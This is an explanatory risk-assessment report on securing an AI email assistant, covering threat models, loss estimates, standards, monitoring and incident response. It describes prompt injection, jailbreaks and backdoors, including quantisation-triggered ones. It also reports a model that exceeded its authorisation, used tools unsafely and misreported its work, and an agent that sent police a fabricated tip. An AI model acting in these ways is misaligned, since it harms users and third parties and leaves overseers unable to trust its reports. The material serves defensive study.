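The assessor first lists what is worth protecting: the contracts in the mailboxes, the ability to send mail in a worker's name, the computing budget and the maker's reputation. She then lists the connections: incoming mail from anyone, the search and send tools, the open model the maker downloaded from its publisher, and the contractor's 3,000 sample replies.

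Two attacker models cover the route through incoming mail.

| | Bulk sender | Thief with a target |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Anything he can sell, from anybody | One firm's bid for a particular job |
| Access | Can email any worker | Can email any worker, and has bought the assistant himself |
| Knowledge | Has read about attacks on similar products | Knows from practice how this one responds |
| Budget | A few hundred pounds, one message to thousands of people | £20,000 and as many private attempts as he likes |

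Neither attacker can touch the training data, so the assessor considers the contractor and the publisher separately. She goes through the threat categories, taking into account the limits the maker plans to build in.

| Threat | What it would look like | Chance in the first year (illustrative) | Evidence | Worst loss with the planned limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out contracts | 26% to almost certain | The maker's tests, published rates, another firm's count of hostile mail | £1 million in a day |
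| Direct prompt injection | A worker talks the assistant out of her firm's rule on contracts | 50% to 95% | Easy to attempt | Small, since she could forward the contract herself |
| Jailbreak | A worker gets it to write something the model's developer forbids | Over 90% | Repeated attempts usually succeed in published tests | Small, since anyone can download the same model |
| Evasion | A reworded email gets past the detector that screens incoming text | Almost certain | Adaptive attacks on published detectors | None by itself; counted in the first row |
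| Poisoning or a backdoor | The sample replies or the downloaded model contain a hidden trigger | 0.1% to 2% | Matching hashes, and two employees who read the replies | £1 million in a day |
| Membership inference or data extraction | An outsider recovers some of the sample replies | 1% to 10% | Small training sets can leak | Almost none, since the contractor invented the names |
| Model extraction | A rival copies the fine-tuned model | 1% to 10% | Little motive | £15,000, the price of the replies |
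| Resource exhaustion | An email sets off a long search | 10% to 90% | Nobody has counted such emails | 13p per request, with a ten-step limit |

Some likely events matter very little here. The jailbreak row would look quite different for a maker whose own model was more dangerous than any that people can download. The range for poisoning is the weakest in the table. In the *SilentCall* experiments, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, a quarter of the contractor's replies. The two employees would probably notice that many if the poison were visible, but they can't inspect any changes the publisher made to the model before the download.

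The assessor bases the range for indirect prompt injection on the maker's own test and Gray Swan's competition. The maker's testers, who had full knowledge of the defences, spent two weeks writing hostile emails, then sent their best one to 500 fresh copies of a test mailbox. It worked 10 times, or 2% of the time (between about 1% and 3.6% allowing for chance). Some attackers will do better and most will do worse, so the assessor uses a range of 0.5% to 20%. The lower end is the lowest rate per attempt in the competition, and the upper end is more than double the highest.

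The number of hostile emails is much less certain. A company with a similar product confirmed about 50 a month across 1,000 mailboxes, or 600 a year. That product only saves drafts, so the maker's assistant may attract far more of them. The assessor uses a range of 60 to 6,000 a year. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.3 to 1,200 hijackings a year, with a middle estimate of 12.

She treats the thief differently because he can practise on his own copy until something works. She assumes that his email always succeeds and that the firms attract at most two such thieves a year.

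### Capping the loss and comparing the options

To cap the loss from both attackers, the maker lets the assistant send out material from at most five old messages per worker per day, and its staff check the logs daily. At £2,000 a contract, a hijacking that they catch within a day costs at most £10,000. A thief would choose the five most valuable contracts, so the maker also lets each firm mark folders that the assistant cannot open. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes similar NIST advice from October 2026, which is to give each agent its own identity with minimal, temporary and revocable access, and to involve a person when the stakes rise. NIST admits that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

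The maker has three versions to choose from. The full version sends mail by itself and is worth £500,000 a year to customers. The second requires a worker to approve every outgoing message, which takes £30,000 of workers' time and stops nine thefts in ten. The third only saves drafts and never searches old mail while a stranger's email is in its input. It is worth £300,000, and hijacking it costs about £100 in wasted or misleading work.

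The assessor also looked at a filter that would cost £60,000 a year and stop half of all thefts. She can reject it without knowing anyone's risk tolerance, because the approval step costs less and stops more thefts. Vassilev and colleagues apply this kind of comparison, called Pareto optimality, to trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. It rules out the plainly worse options but doesn't show which of the rest to choose.

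For those, she subtracts the expected loss from the yearly value. The number of hijackings is the least certain figure, so she repeats the calculation with several estimates of it.

| Hijackings a year | Hostile emails, if 2% succeed | Full version | Approval step | Drafts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 60 | £488,000 | £469,000 | £300,000 |
| 12 | 600 | £380,000 | £458,000 | £299,000 |
| 120 | 6,000 | −£700,000 | £350,000 | £288,000 |
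| 1,200 | 60,000 | −£11.5 million | −£730,000 | £180,000 |

The approval step is the best choice if there are between about 3 and 190 hijackings a year, a wide range that includes the middle estimate. The full version is best if there are fewer, and the drafts-only version is best if there are more. The top of her own range is 1,200, well above the point where drafts-only becomes the best choice. She gets that figure from 6,000 hostile emails and a 20% success rate, neither of which is absurd.

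The directors' £2 million limit on losses rules out the full version even if attacks are rare. If a bulk sender found one wording that worked on every assistant, the full version could lose 1,000 × £10,000, or £10 million, in a day. The approval step would reduce that loss to about £1 million, which is within the limit, because workers wrongly approve only one theft in ten.

The maker could also start with 100 workers for three months. Compared with releasing the approval version to everyone, this would give up about £103,000 of value if there are 12 hijackings a year, and avoid about £164,000 of losses if there are 1,200. If those were the only two possibilities, the smaller release would be worthwhile once the chance of 1,200 hijackings passed 39%. But the number of hijackings among 100 workers may be misleadingly low, since attackers have less reason to target a product with few users.

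The assessor recommends releasing the approval version to everyone, and one director signs for the residual risk. She records what would reverse the decision:

- Staff confirm more than nine hijackings in a month. Planted tests suggest that staff find 60% of them, so nine confirmed means about 15 in all, or 180 a year, close to the point where drafts-only becomes the better choice.
- Workers approve more than one in five of the planted test messages. At that rate a single day's attack could cost more than £2 million.
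- Somebody finds a way around the daily limit, which would make the severity figures worthless.
- The maker adds a tool, changes the model or sells to a firm with much more valuable mail.

Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft from October, recommends listing entries like this from separate systems in *risk registers* and passing these up to senior managers, who can read them alongside the organisation's other risks. A director who sees only the assistant's entry can't tell that the firm is already relying on the same £2 million of insurance for something else.

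### What laws and standards require

None of the main rules and standards would have set the assessor's £2 million limit, and most also leave the choice of method to her.

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where relevant, developers must address threats that include poisoning of data and models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Article 9 requires developers to judge the residual risk acceptable and to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

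These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved their start dates from August 2026 and August 2027 to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and the August 2028 date covers AI in products that already need safety approval. The email assistant is probably in neither group, but the recruiter's system that scores CVs would be in the first.

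The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It has 13 principles and advises developers to use independent testers. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for a technical specification and then for a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. Anyone who claims to meet the standard must analyse threats, including attacks specific to AI, and test for security before release. The standard doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what success rate is too high.

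NIST's Cyber AI Profile, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), is still a preliminary draft, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a newer version since comments closed in January 2026. Mondaq reports that the profile gives each security outcome a priority from 1 to 3 and calls for inventories of models, agents, access keys and datasets. The profile also calls for organisations to standardise how they calculate AI risk, without prescribing a calculation, and to revisit their risk tolerance more often than they would for other software.

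ISO/IEC 27090 is the newest of these documents. The catalogue of Serbia's standards institute gives its publication date as 14 October 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each one's consequences, detection and remedies. It largely leaves out accidents and concentrates on harm to the system's owner rather than to other people. An assessor who relied on it alone would underrate jailbreaks, which mostly harm outsiders.

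| Document | Status in December 2026 | Method | Threshold | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Risk management and testing; details open | Required, but the developer sets it | Required |
| UK code of practice | Published, voluntary | Threat analysis and testing | None | Asked for |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published, voluntary | Threat analysis and testing | None | Required for conformity |
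| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, voluntary | Consistent, but the organisation's own | None | Inventories and data-flow maps |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Published guidance | Advice for each threat | None | Not its main subject |

A maker could comply on paper with a weak assessment by testing the assistant with last year's attacks, setting a generous threshold and documenting everything perfectly. But a fixed legal limit on attack success rates would reward whoever chose the easiest test, since the same model can score 0.5% or 63% depending on how the tester counts.

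### How developers justify a release

Large developers also use system cards to make the case for a release. The robustness section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs from page 13 to page 16 and covers fixed jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several turns, and prompt injection. The sections on alignment, meaning whether the model acts as people intend, and on how well people can monitor it take up about 50 pages. The card lists outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute in the alignment and monitoring sections, and by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, in the alignment section, but it lists none in the robustness section.

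Developers often justify a release in the model's system card by comparing it with the previous model, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 on the same attacks. A better score is a reasonable argument if the new model does the same work. It is a weaker one if the new model also gets more tools or works longer without supervision, because each successful attack can then do more damage. The card also can't establish that the email assistant is secure enough to release, because the assistant's maker adds a mailbox that the model's developer never tested.

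Test results sometimes stop a release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it at the end of September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work, but gave no figure for that bar.

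In these failures, the model exceeded its authorisation with no attacker involved, so the case isn't evidence that a poor score against jailbreaks or prompt injection would have stopped the release. The failures still matter to a security assessor, because an agent that oversteps its instructions unprompted will also test the limits meant to cap the damage. Mint adds that OpenAI faced a trade-off, because the model had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and this persistence is difficult to separate from carrying on without permission.

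### Monitoring and re-testing after release

After release, the maker can start replacing its guesses about attacks with counts. NIST argued in June 2026 for treating AI security as continuous monitoring and updating, but the methods are immature. In a March report on monitoring deployed systems, based on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking. Vassilev and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's proof that detecting adversarial examples is, in general, as hard as classifying them correctly, so monitoring staff will miss some attacks.

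Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that three months pass without a confirmed hijacking. If the true rate is 12 a year and staff find 60% of them, they would expect to confirm 1.8 and would have about a 17% chance of confirming none. Three months without one is compatible with the original estimate. By the rule of three, it also suggests with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 20 a year, so the maker can be fairly comfortable not going back to drafts only. The expected losses would justify dropping the approval step only if the rate were below about 3 a year, and establishing that would take 18 months without a confirmed hijacking. Even then, the directors' £2 million limit would rule it out.

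If staff instead confirm eight hijackings in the quarter, the estimate rises to about 53 a year. The approval step remains the best option, but the maker has a much better estimate than the one it borrowed. Both calculations assume that hijackings are independent, so they could be badly wrong if one sender with one good template caused all eight.

Incident reports from other companies also help, though they can arrive late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents from four laboratories between July and October 2026. In one, a model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police and nobody noticed for 72 days. If the email assistant's maker took that long to notice a thief, its £10,000 daily cap would allow losses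 of £720,000 from a single mailbox. The executive sells security services, and his own tally of over 80 incidents is harder to check. He recommends keeping logs in the systems that an agent acts on, where the agent can't reach them, and treating the agent's account of its actions as a claim, not as evidence.

Any change to the system can make old test results obsolete, even one that looks purely technical. To save money, the maker might *quantise* the model (store its weights with fewer digits). Vassilev and colleagues report that this can reduce robustness, and that attackers can prepare a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful once quantised. A test of the original would miss this. Under the UK code, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has its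 own sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. The email assistant's maker should also retest whenever its supplier changes the model, using its best old attacks alongside new ones.

### When an attack succeeds

Organisations that need to respond to an attack on an AI system have general guidance but little that is specific to AI. NIST's current guide to handling computer incidents is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The practices for AI agents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover only actions that nobody directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so a contract stolen that way would fall outside the practices' definition of a control incident.

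NIST's report on incident management, IR 8621 (November 2026), sets out plans to fill the gap and summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov lists the problems they raised, most of which would affect the email assistant. Conventional monitoring of networks and logins may not detect a prompt injection, because the assistant sends the contracts from its own valid account. Disconnecting one computer may not contain an agent that can still reach other services, so responders also need to revoke its credentials. Investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened, because a model can respond differently to the same text.

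The maker therefore has to save the evidence at the time, including the hostile email, the full text that the model received and the exact version of the model. MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict here, because these records may contain the sensitive information that the firm is trying to protect. The email assistant's records would, since the log of a stolen contract would include the contract's text. One compromise is to keep the full text for a short period under strict access controls, then keep only fingerprints of it and records of the actions taken.

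NIST plans to revise its incident guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction. It also plans guidance on agents, logging and the sharing of incident reports, but MeriTalk notes that the plan sets no deadlines. Until then, investigators' access to the records they need depends largely on contracts, because the model's supplier or the hosting company may hold those records. Workshop participants wanted contracts to cover audit rights, notice of incidents and access to evidence. The maker has the most leverage to get these terms before it signs.
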